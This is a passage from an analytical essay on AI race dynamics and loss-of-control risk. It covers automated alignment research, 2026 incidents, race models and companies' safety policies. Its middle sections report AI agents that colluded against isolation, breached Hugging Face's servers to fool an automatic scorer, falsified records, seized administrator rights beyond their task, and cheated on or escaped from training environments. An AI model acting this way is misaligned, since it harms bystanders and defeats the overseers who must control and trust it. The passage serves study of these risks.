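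Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, retrain small models to correct one fault at a time. The ten faults included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which in this study means agreeing with a user who is wrong. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single processor, and used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements held on a test the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

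Human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favored the automated method, because the 28 researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the automated score was the best of about 150. In two comparisons on sycophancy, most of the fault remained, as the agents closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

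Another of their experiments came closer to the full plan, which needs weaker systems to align stronger ones. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65 per cent in an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. In the main study, monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that more determined cheating might be harder to catch.

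The agents could make progress because all ten faults have tests that produce a score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some of the most important questions have no such test. Nobody can safely release a superintelligence to see whether it does harm, so researchers must infer its behaviour from indirect evidence, which people often do badly. If developers train agents to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. The agents could then produce a convincing report that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of them was trying to mislead anyone.

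Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, are particularly worried about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose that three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but may miss it one time in ten if they share a blind spot, perhaps because copies of the same AI designed them. The risk of error also grows over successive generations of AI. If the assessment at each generation has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

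The two papers do not contradict each other, and Chen and colleagues cite the earlier one when explaining the limits of their results. AI can already help correct faults that people know how to measure. The prospects for automated alignment depend on how much of the danger from a superintelligence will come from such faults.

Developers already have to make judgements from indirect evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". The rating is relevant, but it covers one current model, comes from the company that sells it, and is not a forecast about superintelligence.

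### What developers' agents did in 2026

In May 2026 the research organisation METR described 44 incidents in which AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents had escaped from their test environments, and some had tried to hide what they had done. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* mentions a similar incident with models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

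The most serious case took place at OpenAI in the same month. The company had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into its servers.

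Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing answers was not the agents' main aim, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the proof for any task. But in their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the proof by the intended route.

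Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already in contact with one another took part. A commenter on LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* noted that at least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments although nobody had put it in charge. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gain information for the others. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all in small trials that were easy to spot. The agents were targeting the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary under the same title that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

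Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger isolation, closer monitoring and a quicker response to alarms. OpenAI also slowed some of its research.

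This is strong evidence that training can give present systems goals that their developers did not intend. The agents pursued a passing score at the expense of the task, and they broke limits that they had acknowledged in writing. The behaviour is not confined to one company or one week. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples.

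The incident is also a small example of AI agents seeking power as a means to an end. Nobody asked them to gain administrator rights inside OpenAI or to use other people's computers, but both helped them with what they were trying to do. And the incident shows how far supervision has already fallen behind. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

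Other facts count against the strong version. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and they sometimes came into conflict with one another. They wrote their plans in words that people could later read. Most important, people could still stop them. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to survive or to rule anyone, but it is unknown whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded that question and the question of how the behaviour arose in training. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms.

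A supporter of the normal-technology view could reasonably call the breach a failure of ordinary security, which better isolation and properly checked tasks would have prevented. Researchers who spoke to Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) disagree. They think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The breach also exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies partly on hospitals, banks and other organisations being cautious and adopting AI slowly. These agents were working inside the company that made them, before customers could decide how cautiously to use them.

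Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has read far more of the evidence than most people, but her figure is an impression of how far things have come, not a probability. Drawing conclusions about superintelligence from these agents requires a further inference, because a more capable system might understand better what its developers want but might also be better at evading them. New training might remove the urge to cheat or teach the system to hide it. Nobody can tell from incidents with weaker agents which of these effects will prevail.

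The breach supports premise 4 only in part. The agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI had to postpone other work, but the agents also broke into the servers of another company, which was a bystander. At this level of capability, loss of control is rather like pollution in that the developer suffers only part of the harm, so a purely selfish developer would take too little care. Premise 4 describes a much more capable system, whose escape would leave the developer nowhere safe.

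### How likely loss of control is

Estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Some come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, for experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Others come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rendall and colleagues cite, and from individuals, including Amodei, who is building the technology himself as head of Anthropic.

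| Date | Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| 2022 | Experts in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2023 | AI researchers surveyed | Outcomes as bad as human extinction | 5% (median) |
| 2023 | Belrose and Pope | AI takeover | About 1% |
| April 2024 | Hinton | "Existential threat" from AI | More than 50% |
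| December 2024 | MIRI | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | The expected outcome |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Things go very badly | 25% |
| 2026 | Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |

These figures are rough. Hinton has also called 10 per cent within 20 years a reasonable number, as MIRI records, and the wording of a question can change the answer a lot. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043. That is much more alarming than the median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of disaster, but the two results are compatible because an AI might seek power and fail to get it.

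None of the figures is exactly *p*, the probability that the winner of a race loses control. Most cover several kinds of catastrophe, and many allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within the forecast period. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, thinks only a superintelligence could cause it, and sees a 50 per cent chance that anyone will build one in that time. The implied risk if someone does build one is 10 per cent. A race would presumably raise that risk further.

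Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such probabilities, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate them. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims a precise figure. But a government that decides to race is also making an estimate, that the danger is small enough to accept, and it has no better data.

The weak version of the argument can tolerate a great deal of uncertainty. Suppose a government thinks that the pessimists are probably wrong. It gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that control would fail nine times in ten, and an 80 per cent chance to the view that it would fail one time in a hundred. Its overall estimate should then be

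*p* = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188.

In the first section's example where losing control has a value of −90, restraint is better when *p* is above 6 per cent, so this government should prefer restraint if everyone else will hold back too. With the milder loss of −20, the threshold was 20 per cent, and the same government would only just be willing to race. For *p* to fall below 6 per cent, the government would have to give the pessimists less than about one chance in eighteen of being right. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's judgement, from a 2023 review of the evidence, that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. If that is still true, few governments could justify so much confidence that the pessimists are wrong.

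The probability of an enormous loss must still be substantial. If a tiny chance were enough, the same reasoning would also count against restraint, because holding back might lead to disaster too, for instance if AI could have prevented a pandemic. The 2026 incidents provide some of the evidence the weak version needs, since they show real systems having unintended goals and seeking power as a means to an end. The strong version needs evidence that these tendencies will outlast every attempt to correct them, and experience with systems that people can still switch off has not provided that evidence.

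## How competition lowers the safety that each developer chooses

Each racer can spend its time and money on precautions or on getting ahead, and these choices partly determine how likely the winner is to lose control. Premise 3 is that competition shifts them towards speed. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment research, draw resources away from it and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. They add that the racers most willing to drop precautions may finish first. Formal models help show how strong these pressures are and what would weaken them.

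### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed a model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability of catastrophe is one minus the winner's safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk.

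A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity 0 therefore does not mind which team wins safely, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake, the trailing team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore prefers to overtake whenever

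*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

In equilibrium, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity. A leader who chose more safety than Δ/*e* would lose the race, and one who chose less would take on extra risk without improving its chance of winning. The trailing team takes even fewer precautions, which keeps it just behind the leader and able to win if the leader becomes more careful.

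With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. At enmity 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 60 per cent. A leader who tried for 0.6 at that enmity would fail, because the trailing team would get more from overtaking (almost 0.4) than from staying behind (0.3).

The race hurts both teams in the second case. The leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.5. At enmity 1, only the leader would gain if both took full precautions. The trailing team gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to agree.

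The formula also gives some support to the case for winning the race by a wide margin. At enmity 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 improves safety as much as halving enmity does, and Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead rests on this logic. But the leader in the model uses its whole lead for safety only because the prize is the same however narrowly it wins. A real leader might use some of its lead to get further ahead. The model also takes capabilities as given. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) criticises it for leaving out the incentives behind each player's decision to invest. Without those incentives, the model cannot show whether one side's push for a lead would make the other side push harder.

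A wide gap between the leader and the laggard is not safer in every model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes related work by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of this kind, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

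### More racers, and what they know

For the general case, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners, but when μ is small, recklessness can easily make up for a lack of skill. The table shows the overall chance of catastrophe from their formulas with μ = 4.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
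|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, for reasons that depend on what the teams know. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has a one-in-five chance of winning against four equal rivals. Its precautions matter only if it wins, so it gains less from them than it would in a race of two, while a little extra speed helps it just as much. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from the top two teams being close in capability. The average gap between them is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so going from two teams to five halves the gap, from 1.33 to 0.67 when μ = 4.

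The exception is the middle row at enmity 0.5, where five teams are slightly safer than two. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety only if it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

Knowledge of a rival's position can be dangerous for a similar reason. A strong team that knows only its own strength expects to be ahead, so it can be careful. If it and an equally strong rival learn each other's strength, both see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner emerges only if every team happens to be weak, but once capabilities are public it is enough for the top two to be close. The effect can reverse when skill matters little and enmity is moderate. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and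 67 per cent if everything is public.

Newer findings on the number of racers are mostly consistent with the 2013 result. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

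### When the better team may lose

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the outcome partly a matter of luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score 0.2 higher than the rival's gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

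Luck makes racers more careful, since dropping precautions gains a racer little when the result is mostly chance. It also weakens a result of the 2013 formula, in which the leader's safety level falls to zero as its lead disappears, however mild the enmity. Public information then makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners if they discover they are close. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, public information is the safer arrangement when *m* is below about 6.

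Emery-Xu and colleagues use two Cold War cases to illustrate how information can either prevent or intensify a race. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. Better information might have prevented that race. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 intensified competition by showing the Americans that a close rival had overtaken them, and they launched their own satellite four months later. These cases make it plausible that information changes how hard states race, but they do not test the model's predictions about safety, because they were chosen to illustrate the model and because counts of missiles or satellites do not measure precautions.

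Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the path to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was much smaller and the American effort was growing fast. If AI follows this pattern, the pressure to cut corners will be greatest near the end of the race, when the systems are most capable.

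These racers all choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any moment and watch each other do so. A safety threshold rises steadily by itself, and when the more advanced firm's capability passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh study equilibria in which firms respond to current capabilities and safety. When the danger is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. When it is high, the only one is "pacing", in which a firm that has got too far above the threshold waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Between these extremes both equilibria are possible, so whether the firms race or hold back can depend on what each expects the other to do.

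Openness makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 result differs because each racer decides only once, so it can use news of a close rival only to cut corners. A racer that can keep adjusting can also use that news to check that the rival is still holding back. Developers release a series of AI models over several years, so repeated decisions seem closer to the present race. A single decision may fit a final sprint in which no developer expects another turn.

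### Whether safety always costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from capability, so every precaution slows a team down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow this cost to vary. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that uses *X*ₚ units for performance and *X*ₛ for safety produces

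performance *p* = *BX*ₚ^β and safety *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ),

and avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*). *A* and *B* stand for how productive its safety and performance research are, and α and β for how quickly each improves with more computing power. The important term is θ. When it is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. When it is zero or negative, the conflict between the two is weak or disappears. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

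Safety work helps a developer compete when customers can see the benefit before they buy, or when failures disrupt the developer's own work. A coding agent that falsely reports success is a poor product, and OpenAI had to postpone other work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even a developer that cared only about profit would want to fix such faults. It would have much less incentive to fix a fault that appears only when a system is powerful enough to escape, because no customer will have complained about it. Other precautions make a product less useful by limiting what it does. For example, a carmaker can make automated driving safer by allowing it only on motorways.

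Premise 3 can hold even if some precautions don't slow development. A sensible developer will adopt precautions that save at least as much time as they use, whether or not it has a rival. Competition affects the other precautions, and the premise fails only if those contribute little to preventing loss of control.

The value of θ also determines how the price of computing power affects safety. Jensen and colleagues find that if developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a fall in price lets developers double both budgets. If θ is 0, safety output rises by 41 per cent. If θ is 2, it falls by 29 per cent, because the harm from better performance outweighs the extra safety research. A tax on computing power would therefore increase safety if θ is 2 but reduce it if θ is 0.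 Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them, and they note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does.

They also ask what happens if a government makes computing power cheaper for only one developer. A big enough subsidy makes the race very safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can turn its resources to safety, but a small one can make matters worse. Helping the developer that fears disaster more may even reduce overall safety, since its less cautious rival cuts back on safety to keep up. Giving the most responsible developer a lead therefore works best if the lead is overwhelming, and an attempt that only partly succeeds could increase the danger.

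### Whose precautions count

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach suggests that this is too narrow, since OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, when OpenAI had not won the race. In the main version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, every developer can cause a disaster independently. If each has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two developers and 59 per cent with five.

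Adding the losers' mistakes also changes how racers behave. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share grows. For example, suppose two states at enmity 1 know neither side's capability. If both contribute equally to overall safety, a state's precautions do half as much to protect its own victory as they would if only the winner's safety counted, but slow it down just as much. States that were already cutting corners then halve their safety level. The 2013 assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster therefore makes the race look safer than it would be if losers could cause one too.

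*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why AI companies go too fast. Each company wants to win, and each bears only part of the harm that its speed may cause. The paper models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent. The wish to win accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk. That share falls to about 44 per cent if the danger at full speed is set at 25 per cent.

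The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions, not forecasts. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The model can show how much of the danger would be due to competition if those guesses were right, but it provides no evidence for them. Delay helps in the main example because researchers learn more about safety before the most dangerous systems arrive, but the model does not assume that delay always helps. If all the danger came from having AI systems in use, and was the same at every level of capability, slower development would only prolong it.

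Gan also finds that companies would slow to the jointly chosen pace if each published its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's work would advance every rival's systems, so each would face all the risk it added. Armstrong and colleagues warn about a different kind of openness, in which everyone is told who is ahead but the leader keeps its lead. Gan accepts that real publication falls short of this ideal because it comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals.

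### How bad a catastrophe is

Armstrong and colleagues may seem to assume that a catastrophe is no worse than a hated rival's victory, but the two have equal payoffs only at enmity 1. Below that, catastrophe is worse, and the scale leaves room for it to be far worse. Only the relative distances between the three payoffs affect anyone's choices, so enmity is

*e* = (own safe win − rival's safe win) / (own safe win − catastrophe).

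In the first section's example, winning had a value of 10 and losing control −90. If a rival's safe win has a value of 0, enmity is 10/100, or 0.1, and a lead of 0.2 is more than enough for complete safety. If losing control has a value of only −10, enmity is 0.5 and the same lead leaves a 60 per cent risk. A government that dreads foreign rule almost as much as extinction, and puts a rival's win at −80, has an enmity of 0.9. Enmity in the model therefore measures fear of catastrophe as well as hostility, and two bitter rivals could have a low value if both thought that losing control was much worse than losing the race. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* makes the cost of catastrophe a separate variable.)

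Low enmity does not ensure safety when the racers are almost level. At enmity 0.1 and a lead of 0.02, the leader's safety level is again 0.2 and the risk is 80 per cent. The result also assumes that the teams know how dangerous their own systems are. Experts disagree widely about the danger, so a developer could easily believe it had chosen a high safety level when it had not. Jensen and colleagues allow for such mistakes by letting developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. A developer that thinks safety is easy to achieve sees less need to invest in it.

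### How people play the game

Experiments can test whether people respond to competition as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines whether players' choices depend mainly on the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race. Falling behind made players choose unsafe development, which fits the 2013 model, where the trailing team takes fewer precautions than the leader.

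*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and sets out its rules. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but it adds to a risk that takes effect only at the end and only for the company that is ahead. If that company is unlucky, it loses everything it has earned, including the prize. Its rival loses nothing, so the game leaves out the shared catastrophe that premise 4 describes. People might be more careful if one player's recklessness could ruin both, though a player who is losing would still be tempted to take the risk.

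## How AI companies have behaved under competition

Players in a laboratory game have little at stake, so the conduct of real companies is a better test of premise 3, the claim that competition makes a loss of control more likely. It is also harder to interpret, because an experimenter can remove a player's rival and see what changes, but nobody can observe how OpenAI would operate without Anthropic. A company may drop a precaution to save money or because it decided the precaution did no good, and even a company that adds precautions may take fewer than it would without rivals. The most direct evidence comes from the written safety policies of two companies, in which they explain how their precautions depend on what rivals do.

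### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that OpenAI must have in place before releasing a model with those capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a revision that allows it to adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Critics objected to this provision, according to Fortune (2025).

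The clause makes some sense for misuse. Somebody who wants help with a cyberattack will pick whichever model refuses least, so OpenAI's refusals protect fewer people once a rival sells an equally able model without them. Loss of control is different, because each company's systems can escape independently. If a careless rival runs a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster and OpenAI runs a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 10.9 per cent. If OpenAI relaxed its precautions until its own risk was also 10 per cent, that chance would rise to 19 per cent. The condition about overall risk ought to rule this out, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

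The clause was probably still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI linked to the April 2025 announcement as its current Preparedness Framework in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company has promised to revise the framework, so the clause may not last. OpenAI did not invoke it in either of its two long statements on the pauses of summer 2026. The clause shows that OpenAI wants to be free to relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not that it has done so.

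Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise it had made in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider.

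Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the fullest explanation. It describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew its promise because of what rivals might do.

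The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports Anthropic's worry only if a developer has several rivals that are close to one another. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. Without a pledge, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of catastrophe is 60 per cent. If it pledges complete safety and has a single rival that believes it, the rival can win with a safety level just below 0.8, so the risk falls to about 20 per cent. But if it has two equally matched rivals that believe it, they race each other, cutting precautions until neither takes any, and the risk rises to 100 per cent. More generally, a pledge increases the risk if the gap between the next two racers is smaller than the leader's lead. Whether Anthropic was right to withdraw its pledge therefore depends partly on how close its rivals are to one another, which outsiders can only estimate.

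Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower commitments about competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it is probably the reason AI progress has doubled in speed.

- **Clear lead.** If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
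- **Careful rivals.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.
- **A better precaution elsewhere.** If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

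The first commitment resembles the leader's choice in the 2013 model, which is to give up its lead for safety but not fall behind. The second matches how a player behaves in a trust dilemma, holding back as long as the others do. No commitment covers the case where Anthropic lacks a clear lead and at least one close rival is careless, although that is the race its critics fear most. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It could still pause in this case, but rivals, customers and employees can no longer hold it to a promise to do so.

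Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy loosened some commitments, but under it Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, sends some of them to outside reviewers and publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals. These duties take work but rarely require a company to stop development, so a company under time pressure will find them easier to keep than a promise to pause.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers it an oversimplification to say that Anthropic retreated under competitive pressure, but not wrong. Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, he reports, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. This loss of trust could itself make the race worse. A developer who would hold back if its rivals did needs some reason to believe them, and a company that has replaced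 one pledge may find it harder to persuade others of the next.

### When growth outruns supervision

As its work sped up, Anthropic was by spring 2026 producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its checking systems could examine them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Much of a model's training uses these environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a badly made one can teach the model to cheat. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Some training runs had also accidentally scored the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

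In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use. To learn how much such faults matter, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations this model was prone to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, sometimes simply to score better. In the same simulations, the model before this training and several models that Anthropic had released misbehaved less severely.

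This is the most concrete link between haste and loss of control that a developer has published. Tasks arrived faster than anyone could check them, some rewarded cheating, and cheating on that scale can make a model willing to do harm. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the haste, because a company without rivals might also add tasks faster than it could check them. Anthropic gives no reason for the increased pace. Its experiment also concentrated in one model the faults it had been trying to remove from its products.

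OpenAI's checks also had gaps. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that until July 2026 it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every case in which a model could use tools. Anthropic admits that it had relied on a single layer of defence for some of its tests. Neither company says it knowingly left a gap to save time.

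A reorganisation at OpenAI looked more like a deliberate cut. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for different dangers, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes, but the two accounts still differ on whether a Preparedness team exists as well.

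Even in the Financial Times's account, rivalry is only one possible motive. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that OpenAI called the change "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. It also reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. The new structure alone does not show whether OpenAI takes fewer precautions, because a single team can spot dangers that cross subjects, while specialists inside research teams may have more influence on daily work. During the following weeks, the company stopped a good deal of research on safety grounds.

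### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work several times in 2026, without any agreement that obliged the other to do the same.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training tasks | About a month | Resumed with new checks |
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
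| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
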